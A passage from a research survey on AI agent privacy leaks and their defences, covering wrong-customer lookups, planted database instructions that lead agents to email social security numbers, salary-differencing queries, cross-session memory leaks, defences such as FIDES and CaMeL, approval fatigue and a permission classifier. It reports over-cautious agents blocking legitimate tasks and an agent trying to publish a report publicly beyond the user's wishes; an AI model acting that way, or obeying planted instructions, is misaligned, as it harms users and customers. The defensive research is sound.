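| Original, other customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| Original, right customer first | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 65.0% |
| Full listing | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Masked listing | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

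With the original lookup, the outcome depended on the order of customers in the database. If the other customer came first, the agent found an account with the right name and zip code and usually assumed it was the caller's. In about a quarter of conversations, it changed that account or charged that customer's payment method. In most of those, it never questioned whether it had the right person. The disclosures probably happened during ordinary service, such as when the agent read out recent orders to the wrong person.

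With the full listing, agents could see the ambiguity, so they rarely changed the wrong account without questioning it. But they usually opened both profiles to tell the customers apart, and in nearly a third of conversations they repeated something from the wrong one. The masked listing prevented most of that, but agents read out both street names when asking the customer to choose between the candidates, so a caller could learn which street the other customer lived on.

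The zeros for the street check follow from its design, since the tool never shows the agent the other account if the customer truthfully gives the right street. The experiment measured whether agents could still do their job, and they could, completing 66.5 percent of tasks compared with 66.0 percent when only one customer matched. The street check also tells the agent which detail to ask for, and the experiment does not separate that benefit from the benefit of withholding the candidates.

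The researchers ran two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 40 of the tasks. When the original lookup returned the other customer first, Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 conversations and Sol in 7. Opus 5.5 disclosed the other customer's data in 39 conversations and Sol in 35. With the full listing, neither model did any harm, but Opus 5.5 completed only 17 tasks and Sol 19, about half as many as when one customer matched. With the masked listing, the models could leak the other customer's street in 37 tasks. Opus 5.5 named it once and Sol 31 times. With the street check, neither model did any harm, and Opus 5.5 completed 35 tasks and Sol 29, close to their usual rates.

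### Why better models failed too

Another experiment in the same paper helps to explain these failures. Agents were asked, for example, to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched. If the search showed only one but reported a total of two, Opus 5.5, Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second one and never cancelled anything. If the search showed one and gave no sign of another, they cancelled it in 93 to 100 percent of runs. The 36 older agents were worse at using the total. On average, they acted in 54 percent of runs when the search showed one reservation and reported the total, and in 20 percent when it listed both.

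Newer models therefore respond much better to a warning, but they still need one. The researchers prove that any agent has this limit. If everything the agent may read is the same whether one record matches or two, it is equally likely to act before asking a question in both cases. Training can make the agent more cautious, but it will then be just as cautious with the many customers whose names are unique.

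In the retail test, that caution also blocked legitimate requests. The researchers added a note to the lookup saying that other customers might match, and a sentence to the shop's policy saying that such a result does not authenticate anyone. The two newest models then stopped changing accounts at all, so they no longer changed the wrong ones. When only one customer matched, they completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67, because they were waiting for an email address that the simulated customers did not have.

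Asking a question helps only if the answer can show which account is the right one. In the runs with the original lookup, with and without the note, the two models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes came after a reply that fitted both customers.

The collision in this experiment is artificial and may seldom occur in this form in real shops. The researchers used a language model to classify the source code of 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several matches, three of them from benchmarks. Many other tools cut off long results without a warning, but nearly all of them return at least ten records, so two customers with the same name would both appear.

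The simulated customer was also truthful. An impostor may know the customer's street, so a street address doesn't prove identity, and the researchers say that a real deployment needs authentication as well. The address also can't distinguish a father and son who share a name and a house. The street check would then return an error, which protects both accounts but leaves an honest caller without help. A login before the conversation would avoid both problems.

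### A privileged employee's harmless question

A login identifies the user, but the agent may also be following text that someone else wrote. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *OMNI-LEAK*, with access control in place. They built a personnel system around an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits a request among other agents. One of these agents queried a database and another sent email.

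The database had a public table and a private one that contained employees' social security numbers. The database agent had the same access rights as whoever was using the system. It could not read the private table for an ordinary user, or even discover that the table existed, so an unprivileged attacker gained nothing by talking to it.

The attacker instead wrote an instruction into the department name field of the public table. Later, a privileged employee asked a question such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the planted instruction, used the employee's rights to fetch the social security numbers, and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to forward them. The orchestrator then had the email agent send them to the attacker. The employee had permission to read everything the agents read.

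Naik and colleagues tested five models with ten planted instructions. They wrote each instruction in two versions, one for an attacker who knew the database's structure and one for an attacker who didn't. They combined each version with five harmless questions and three sizes of database, and ran every combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the numbers reached the attacker's address.

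When the attacker did not know the database's structure, GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once every 7 to 9 questions, depending on the size of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once every 14 to 20 questions, and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini did not leak. Knowing the structure made the attack only somewhat easier, so a company gains little by keeping the structure secret.

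Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in the original system, but leaks occurred in variants of it. One variant had no email agent, and the planted instruction was to put the numbers in the public table instead. Sonnet 4 then leaked once every 78 to 500 questions. In another variant, Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, and the system leaked once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Sonnet 4 saw no sign of an attack. A company that picks a robust model for the agent its staff talk to can therefore still leak data through a cheaper model behind it.

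All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably leak less often. Naik and colleagues argue that even a low rate is dangerous, since one leak in 500 questions could expose a company of 100 people within five days. That estimate is pessimistic because it requires all 100 people to be privileged employees who each ask about one question a day, and every question to involve the planted text.

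The paper concludes that access control is not enough, and recommends screening what people enter into the database and monitoring the messages between agents. As in the GitHub MCP demonstration, a narrower credential might have been enough, since a question about Mark's department needs only the public table. But some software would have to decide which tables a question needs before the agent has read anything. Blocking emails that contain social security numbers would not require that decision, but it would not stop the variant that copied the numbers into the public table.

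### Two averages that reveal a salary

Some leaks need neither a mistaken identity nor a planted instruction. Suppose a company lets its managers ask an agent for average salaries, but not for anyone's own salary. A manager asks for the average in a team of five, and then for the average without Ana:

```
all five:      average 52,000    total = 5 × 52,000 = 260,000
without Ana:   average 45,000    total = 4 × 45,000 = 180,000

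Ana's salary = 260,000 − 180,000 = 80,000
```

The company's rule permits both answers. A minimum group size of four would not help, because both groups are large enough. Rounding helps a little, but it protects small teams least. If the agent rounds each average to the nearest thousand, each can be off by 500, so the calculated salary can be off by up to 5 × 500 + 4 × 500 = 4,500. In a department of 100 people, the error could reach 99,500, which would hide most salaries.

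Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, describe the same trick with tax records. The attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without a region that has only one taxpayer. They tested two forms of this attack on six data-analysis agents, with 25 attempts per form on each. The attacker either asks each question himself (the step-by-step form) or states a goal and lets the agent plan the questions.

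The step-by-step form succeeded in 8 to 44 percent of attempts on four open-source agents, in 12 percent on Google's BigQuery agent and never on Databricks' Genie. When the agent planned the questions, the rates were 20 to 40 percent on the open-source agents, 12 percent on the BigQuery agent and 4 percent (a single success) on Genie.

Wang and colleagues also ran one of the open-source agents, DB-GPT, on four different models:

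| Model | Attacker asks step by step | Agent plans the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44% | 40% |

Every model did worse against the step-by-step form of the attack, although 25 attempts are too few to measure the differences well. A likely reason is that a request for one average looks like routine work, while stating the goal reveals the attacker's purpose.

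These rates may include more than leaks from permitted answers. Wang and colleagues also link both forms to database connections with excessive rights, so some attempts may have succeeded because the agent read records that the user was not allowed to see. The risk is greater for agents that analyse data for staff than for the shop's support agent, which has little reason to give customers averages.

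Wang and colleagues conclude that a system must track what it releases over a whole session, because no single query reveals the leak. One established method is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each answer so that including or omitting any one person barely changes the probability of any result. Each further answer weakens the protection, so the system needs a limit on the total privacy loss, called a privacy budget. Lahjouji and Colaco say that tracking this budget across an agent's many queries is an open problem.

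A budget for each session could still miss the manager in this example. He could ask for the team's average in May, before Ana joins, and again in June, without ever mentioning her. The system would have to track each manager's budget across sessions, and even then two managers could compare their answers.

### What the agent remembers

An agent with a memory can also carry data from one person's session into another's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this failure. It uses the term *data isolation* for the property that a secure agent should have.

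Let *x* be the information that an agent puts into an action, such as a reply or an email, and let *D* be the set of destinations that receive it. *L*(*x*) is the set of sources that *x* came from. *R* is the set of permitted flows, so a pair (*s*, *d*) belongs to *R* if data from source *s* may go to destination *d*. The action respects data isolation if:

```
(s, d) ∈ R   for every s in L(x) and every d in D
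```

Suppose Ana asks a shop's agent about a parcel on Monday, and the agent saves a note that contains her address. On Friday Ben asks about his own parcel. The memory returns Ana's note because it resembles Ben's question, and the agent includes her address in its reply to him. Here *L*(*x*) contains Ana, *D* contains Ben, and the pair (Ana, Ben) is not in *R*, so the reply violates data isolation.

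No permission check on the order database would catch this leak. On Monday the agent properly read Ana's record on her behalf. On Friday it read only its own memory and Ben's record, so the database had no request for Ana's data to reject.

Siu and colleagues give a similar example for coding. An agent sees an administrator's password while debugging a test system and, several days later, uses it for an unrelated job on the live system. The live system accepts the password because it is valid. An agent's memory can also hold false permissions. If an agent reads in a malicious document that Alice has temporary administrator rights and saves this as a fact, it may later give her access. A server that checks Alice's rights independently would still refuse her request.

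The definition is hard to apply because there is no reliable way to trace a sentence from a language model back to its sources. Siu and colleagues therefore present *L* as an ideal that describes what a perfect check would need to know. If the shop labelled each reply by its whole prompt, as FIDES does, Ana's note would block the reply even if the model had ignored the note. The shop could more simply store notes by verified customer.

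Siu and colleagues note that current benchmarks typically clear an agent's memory between tasks, which hides this kind of leak. If the tester deletes Ana's note before Ben's session begins, an agent that would have disclosed her address gets a perfect score. To detect the leak, a tester must run Ana's session, keep the memory, run Ben's session, and search everything the agent sent during Ben's session for details that appear only in Ana's record.

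The framework contains no measured leak rates, but the shared memory in *Whose Credential Is It?* showed that the conditions for a leak are easy to produce. Lahjouji and Colaco also cite attacks that get agents to reveal other users' stored records. They add that no defence in their survey can yet delete or revoke data that an agent has already written to its memory. If Ana asks the shop to erase her data, the shop may delete her order history while the agent's notes about her remain.

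### Which safeguards cover these leaks

Lahjouji and Colaco compared published defences by the kinds of leak each one addresses. The two risks they consider least protected are leaks that build up from several permitted outputs and inferences that someone draws across sessions. Only information-flow control covered both, so they recommend it to developers who can adopt only one advanced defence. Their comparison shows what each defence is designed to address, but is weaker evidence of how well it works. They also found no benchmark that takes an agent through databases, files, memory and other tools under a single privacy policy, so combinations of defences are hard to test as a whole.

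Their advice works well for the personnel system and the shared memory, because in both cases a label on the data could block the action that discloses it. It works less well for the two averages. Under strict labels, an average of five salaries carries the restrictions of all five, so the manager could not see any average. A company that wants managers to see averages must make an exception, and that exception would allow both of the manager's questions. A system with flow restrictions would then also need to keep a running account of past answers, as differential privacy does.

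The table below compares how far delegated tokens, flow restrictions and the model's own refusal protect against each leak.

| Leak | Delegated token | Flow restrictions | Model refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns the wrong customer | Strong if the customer logs in first. Useless if the shop issues the token on the strength of the same name and zip code. | Strong if the session belongs to a verified customer, whose identity the software can compare with the label. Otherwise weak. | Weak if the lookup hides the second match, because the model sees nothing unusual. Much better if the lookup reports it. |
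| A privileged employee's question triggers a planted instruction | Weak, because the employee may read the data. A token limited to the task would help. | Strong if the labels are correct and the rules cover every outbound channel, including shared tables. | Partial. Some models resisted, but a weaker model in the chain can hide the attack from a stronger one. |
| Permitted answers reveal a secret in combination | Weak, because the user may ask each question. | Partial. Labels must come with a record of earlier answers. | Weak against separate questions that look routine. Better if the attacker states his goal. |
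| Memory carries data into another person's session | Weak if it protects only the database. Strong if the memory also checks whose notes it returns. | Strong if each note keeps its label in storage. | Partial. The model can withhold another customer's note only if it can tell whose note it is. |

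## What stricter designs and human approval cost

Flow restrictions protect well against several of the leaks just described, but they also stop agents from finishing some legitimate work. A company is unlikely to keep a safeguard that makes its agent fail half its tasks, however well it protects data. Researchers usually measure the lost work by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the safeguard and comparing how many it completes.

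### AgentDojo

Most of these measurements use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 36 attacker goals. These are spread across four simulated settings: an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. The tester pairs each task with each goal from the same setting, plants the attacker's text where the agent will read it, and checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it carried out the attacker's goal.

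The scoring has known faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a run in which the planted text replaced the bill, so no agent could have paid it. The completion rates below avoid this problem because they come from runs without attacks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the harmful call but a safeguard blocks it. AgentDojo reported three such successes against FIDES with its policy checks on, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and judged that none was real.

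### Completion rates under stricter designs

With GPT-4o, FIDES reduced successful attacks from 152 to zero. The task completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, fell from about 82 to 52 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are too old to describe current agents. Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o handled hidden variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. Other failures were intended. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to restrict.

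*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and three other designs on newer models. Progent checks tool calls against a policy. DRIFT plans first, then uses a language model to judge whether later changes to the plan are acceptable. ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. The table pools the results for the bank, Slack and travel settings, which together contain 57 tasks. The attacker had six rounds to improve each planted text.

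| Design | DeepSeek V4 Flash: tasks completed | DeepSeek V4 Flash: attacks succeeded | Claude Haiku 4.5: tasks completed | Claude Haiku 4.5: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 89% | 16.5% | 70% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 39% | 0.5% | 40% | 0.5% |
| DRIFT | 60% | 2.8% | 46% | 1.5% |
| Progent | 79% | 4.6% | 63% | 0.5% |
| ROPE | 74% | 1.5% | at least 63% | 0.3% |

CaMeL's effect on task completion depended heavily on the kind of task. With Haiku 4.5, it completed 55 percent of the travel tasks, the same as the unprotected agent, but only 24 percent of the Slack tasks, compared with the unprotected agent's 95 percent. Costa and colleagues classified 43 percent of the Slack tasks, but only 10 percent of the travel tasks, as ones where the agent has to read untrusted text to know what to do next. This may explain the drop on Slack tasks, because CaMeL has to finish its plan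 before it reads that text.

Haiku 4.5 already resisted most of these attacks, so adding CaMeL prevented only about one more success per 75 attacks, while the agent completed 30 fewer tasks out of every 100. That tradeoff is poor against an attacker who stops after six rounds. It looks better against one who keeps trying, because persistence tends to weaken a model's resistance but not CaMeL's restrictions.

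ROPE has the best balance in the table, although Ma and three of the colleagues also built it, so an independent test would be more convincing. Two classifiers that screen incoming text, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced task completion by a quarter to a half on every model because they also removed text the agent needed. PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt.

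*SPA* (2026) describes a design for agents that keep results between requests and reports a similar trade-off. On AgentDojo, flow control reduced the design's completion rate from 53 to 29 percent and its attack success rate from 0.4 percent to zero. In a variant that plans with abstract tools and chooses the real ones later, flow control reduced completion from 14.1 to 6.7 percent, and no attacks succeeded with or without it.

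Stricter designs can require extra preparation. CaMeL writes a program to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that agents needed these descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks. AgentDojo doesn't supply them, so someone has to write them. This is modest work for a fixed set of tools, but a tester who skips it will make CaMeL look worse than it is.

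There is less evidence on added time and tokens. Costa and colleagues say that each question to the isolated model lengthens a FIDES run and uses more tokens, but they did not measure the increase. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that benchmarks record time, token use and how often an agent interrupts its user.

### When the plan has to change

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo's tasks are too easy for designs that plan in advance. By their count, which is stricter than Costa and colleagues', only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to make a new plan partway through, compared with all 60 in their own benchmark. Their tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as an instruction to log in on a checkout page.

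Unprotected GPT-4o completed 53 percent of these tasks, and 38 percent of attacks against it succeeded. It completed 30 percent with DRIFT and 7 percent with Progent, and less than 2 percent of attacks succeeded with either defense. No attack succeeded with CaMeL, but that means little because neither GPT-4o nor any of the other three models in the main comparison completed any tasks with it.

The main comparison used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so most of these rates are out of date. CaMeL's rate of zero is more likely to hold for newer models, because a better model still can't base its plan on text it hasn't read. That zero is also a worst case, since Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require replanning. They also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, so a person couldn't approve a change of plan.

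Restricting data flow does not always require a fixed plan. When Ma and colleagues ran ROPE on the same 60 tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 43 percent, compared with 47 percent without protection, and the attack success rate fell from 59 to 3 percent. Completion fell more on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 to 25 percent.

### Comparing agents by their interruptions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is unfair to stricter designs. It compares a restricted agent that works alone with an unprotected agent that can do anything, but many real agents ask a person before each consequential action. With flow control, an agent can ask less often because it needs approval only when an action would break a rule.

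On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. When nobody was available to approve anything, the ordinary agent completed 24 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 percent. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the applicable rules so that it can plan around them, completed 59 percent.

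In a second test, on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack. With o4-mini, it completed 73 percent of the GitLab tasks, while the ordinary agent, often confused by planted instructions, completed 65 percent. Prudentia took about as many turns as the ordinary agent on both sites. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task requires it to act on what a stranger wrote.

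These models are also too old for the exact rates to describe current agents. The argument for counting approvals still applies, but only if the alternative is an agent that asks for approval. Many programmers have turned off approval requests, and for them a restricted agent fails more tasks and interrupts more often.

### The case for asking a person

A person who sees an action before it happens can stop a leak whatever its cause. Glow's screenshots would have stayed private if each developer had refused to let the agent create a public repository. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that flow control can't fully replace this check because it doesn't catch every misunderstanding or mistake by the model. Approval also works without labels on the data. DevClass notes that the MCP specification calls for people to approve tool calls.

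The protection depends on whether people read what they approve. Users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of the commands were bad. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do object when a question seems worth considering.

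In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this decline *approval fatigue*, meaning that people read each prompt less carefully as they see more of them.

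The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose passwords were at risk. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these prompts with a classifier. Even so, approval would be a reliable defence only if people were several times more careful in real work than the testers were.

Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is almost as broad as approving everything. Standing approvals have also leaked passwords by saving them in settings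 files.

### Asking less often

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. The user sets which folders and network addresses the agent may reach, and the agent needs fewer approvals within those limits (InfoQ, 2025). The sandbox cut the number of prompts by up to 84 percent in Anthropic's internal testing, according to joshuaberkowitz.us. However, someone must configure each new capability, and Anthropic says that work requiring network or host access breaks the isolation.

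*Auto mode*, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. The agent can read files and edit the project freely, while the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions.

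In the study with paid testers, this classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 simulated data leaks. The earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

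The classifier can catch leaks like Glow's. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode blocked the attempt. The classifier also checks whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there.

### Harmless steps and useful prompts

Asking for approval at every step can fail even with an attentive reviewer. Suppose the programmer's agent asks to read a public issue, then to read a private design document, and then to post a comment on the issue. Each request looks routine by itself, but the comment contains text from the private document. If the last prompt shows the comment but not where its text came from, the programmer may not notice the leak.

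Meged's attack on Anthropic's pipeline worked this way, though software gave the approvals. A useful prompt would show the user that the comment contains text from a private repository and that anyone will be able to read it. FIDES's labels could supply that information. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels and sources to the user but leave the design of such prompts to future work.

Prudentia can also let the user approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but protection then depends on the user noticing any planted item in the list.

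*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working policy for coding agents on a scientific computing platform. The agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project, but they must ask before submitting a job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a changed settings file could give them more permissions.

The recorded leaks suggest that agents should also ask for approval before any action that makes private material available to more people. Permanently deleting something and using a credential the user didn't provide also seem worth an interruption. These suggestions are inferred from past cases, because no trial has compared which prompts people read carefully.

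A company can at least test its own reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends occasionally showing them a proposed action that contains a serious error, and having software block it if they approve it. If most reviewers approve it, the agent is in practice working without supervision.

### Support agents and coding agents

A shop's support agent needs only a few simple tools, so strict limits should make it only slightly less useful. The best evidence is the street check, which did not noticeably reduce the share of tasks that agents completed. That result covers only one restriction in a simulated shop, and the effect of turning away requests the designers didn't foresee remains unmeasured.

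Coding agents often get open-ended requests, such as "Work through the open issues", where text written by strangers determines much of what the agent does. These requests are easier to attack. In Ma and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, 54 percent of attacks succeeded when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 17 percent when the request specified everything. The strictest designs prevent many of these attacks by not letting outside text determine the action, but this also prevents the agent from carrying out open-ended requests. The same limits should therefore reduce a coding agent's usefulness more than a support agent's.

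No benchmark has tested that comparison directly. AgentDyn's GitHub and shopping tasks come closest, and their results suggest the opposite. With DRIFT, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 65 to 35 percent on the GitHub tasks and from 35 to 10 percent on the shopping tasks, which is a proportionally larger drop for shopping. But the shopping agent works for a buyer across many applications and has 39 tools, far more than a shop's support agent needs. The GitHub tasks mostly involve managing repositories, not writing and testing code, and each group has only 20 tasks.

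Human approval, by contrast, is probably more practical for coding agents than for customer-service agents. A programmer is usually present and knows the project well enough to judge an unusual step. A customer talking to a support agent can confirm a change to his own account, but he can't be allowed to approve access to someone else's. An employee would have to do that, and a shop that pays someone to approve every order lookup saves little by using an agent. It could require employee approval only in rare cases, such as a disputed account recovery.

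## Who is responsible for the fix

Each of these safeguards takes money or effort, and it is often unclear who should provide it. A developer such as OpenAI trains the model. A platform vendor such as Salesforce or ServiceNow supplies the software that connects the model to tools and data. A deployer, such as the shop, turns the agent on and gives it access to customers' records. After a leak, each can point to something that only one of the others could have changed.

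### What each company controls

Vendors argue that they can't know which data a customer will connect. An agent that emails sales leads may be harmless at a company whose leads are all public business addresses, but dangerous at a clinic. The model's developer knows even less about the data, since the same model may summarise news for one business and open patient files for another. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the main public catalogue of software flaws, record its AI working group's view that most problems arise in the applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. Meta's missing address check fits that view.

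Deployers argue that they can't see inside the model or retrain it, and that a model upgrade may change their agent's behavior even if they have changed nothing. On a hosted platform, they can't repair the surrounding software either. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak on its own systems, and according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), users had nothing further to do. Before the fix, deployers could have disconnected the agent from customer data or stopped it from sending email.

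Responsibility for default settings is the hardest to assign, because the vendor chooses them and the customer can change them. AppOmni attributes the ServiceNow attack entirely to settings under the customer's control, but adds that users often don't notice that agents are grouped automatically. A customer who knew about the setting could have prevented the leak, but the vendor was in a much better position to know about it and could have protected every customer who never checked the setting by changing the default.

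### How vendors classified the findings

ServiceNow sells a set of specialised agents that cooperate on larger jobs, which gave it a reason beyond avoiding blame to call their behaviour intended. Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would really fix the problem, but conceded that requiring approval would undercut the automation customers pay for. He wanted ServiceNow to at least leave the feature off until a customer asked for it.

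Salesforce took a similar position on PipeLeak at first. It acknowledged the prompt injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve such actions. Capsule replied that the default was insecure and that approving every action defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce then said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times, which was relaying an updated VentureBeat report. Claw Times adds that agents now need confirmation by default before they act through email. This change probably explains why earlier reports disagreed about whether a fix existed.

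Before this change, Salesforce had already taken responsibility for correcting one risky default. According to its *Security Advisories*, in August 2025 the company started requiring confirmation before Agentforce updated customers' contact details, citing prompt injection.

Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gives two weaknesses a single severity score of 10.0. In automated pipelines, the program trusted configuration files in its working folder, so a stranger's files could make it run commands without manipulating the model. In a mode that approves actions automatically, the program also ignored the operator's list of permitted commands. Prompt injection could exploit this second weakness. Because the score covers both, it is poor evidence of how seriously Google takes prompt injection alone.

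Google split the work of the fix between itself and operators. The new version trusts no folder in a pipeline until the operator approves it, and enforces the list of commands. Operators had to review their own workflows, and Google warned that some workflows would stop working.

The table also includes EchoLeak, from 2025, and SearchLeak, which Microsoft patched in June 2026. Both are flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a worker's email and files.

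| Finding | Vendor's response | Severity score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agents enlisting others | Intended behaviour, with new documentation | None reported | |
| PipeLeak | Customer configuration, then a new default | None reported | |
| ForcedLeak | Enforced a list of trusted addresses | 9.4 | Noma, which found it |
| ShareLeak | CVE number and patch | 7.5 | Microsoft |
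| EchoLeak | CVE number | 9.3 | Microsoft's CVE entry |
| SearchLeak | CVE number and patch | 6.5 | Microsoft |
| Gemini CLI | Advisory and new defaults | 10.0 | Google's advisory |

Dataconomy (2025) reports that Noma itself assigned ForcedLeak's severity score of 9.4. A security company gains attention from a high score and a vendor benefits from a low one, so it helps to know who assigned each score before comparing two findings.

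### What a CVE number records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. At a forum the programme held in July, Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether a company should fix it first (CVE Program, 2026).

The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them software vendors, to assign CVE numbers. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the product's own vendor, the first opportunity to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides. If the flaw is not yet public and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has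 to open a dispute. Vendors therefore have a large say in whether their own defaults count as flaws, but they don't make the final decision.

The rules support ServiceNow's position less than its reply might suggest. Assigners should normally treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, particularly if its effects are surprising or poorly documented. They may exempt a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. ServiceNow's new documentation strengthens its claim to that exemption, but when Costello found the behaviour, many administrators apparently didn't know their agents could recruit each other. Under the present rules, he would have had a good case for a number.

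Another rule excludes most new wordings of an old attack. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. A message that slips past a prompt injection classifier would therefore usually be excluded. The rule sensibly keeps the catalogue from filling up with paraphrases, but it also means that an agent can remain easy to manipulate without the catalogue having an entry for the problem.

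It is also hard to say which product is at fault. Zafran, a security company, observes that the traditional system assumes a defect with a clear cause, reproducible steps, affected versions and a vendor who can repair it. A manipulated agent may have none of these, because the problem could lie in the model, the retrieved data, the tools or the hosting. When a product is vulnerable because of a component it is built on, the CVE numbering depends on whether there is a secure way to use that component. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. Otherwise, a single number for the component covers them all.

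For language models, the result of that test depends on the point that the developers and everyone else disagree about. A support agent can securely use a model that sometimes obeys strangers if its server checks every record, so a shop that omits the check has a flaw of its own. It is less clear whether a coding agent can use a model securely when it must read strangers' text, private files and the web in one session.

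Capsule called Microsoft's decision to assign ShareLeak a CVE number "highly unusual", according to Claw Times. Such numbers are becoming less rare. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 CVE records under prompt injection, the latest from November 2026. That is an undercount because it leaves out ShareLeak, which is classified as command injection.

CVE numbers have not always gone to the flaws where customers most needed them. The organizations that assign them should publish and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if other parties have to act on it. ShareLeak got a number although customers had nothing to install. PipeLeak had none when Capsule disclosed it, although customers had to turn on approvals themselves at the time.

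### What a CVSS score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that the base score combines fixed features of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, whether a user must act, and how badly the flaw damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score often describes a worst case, so security teams have to adjust it for their own systems.

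Consider a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, with low complexity and no login, and that exposes confidential data without altering anything. In version 3.1 of the system, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

```
impact          = 6.42 × 0.56                              = 3.595
exploitability  = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85         = 3.887
score           = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

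If the victim must click a link, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62:
exploitability  = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62         = 2.835
score           = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5
```

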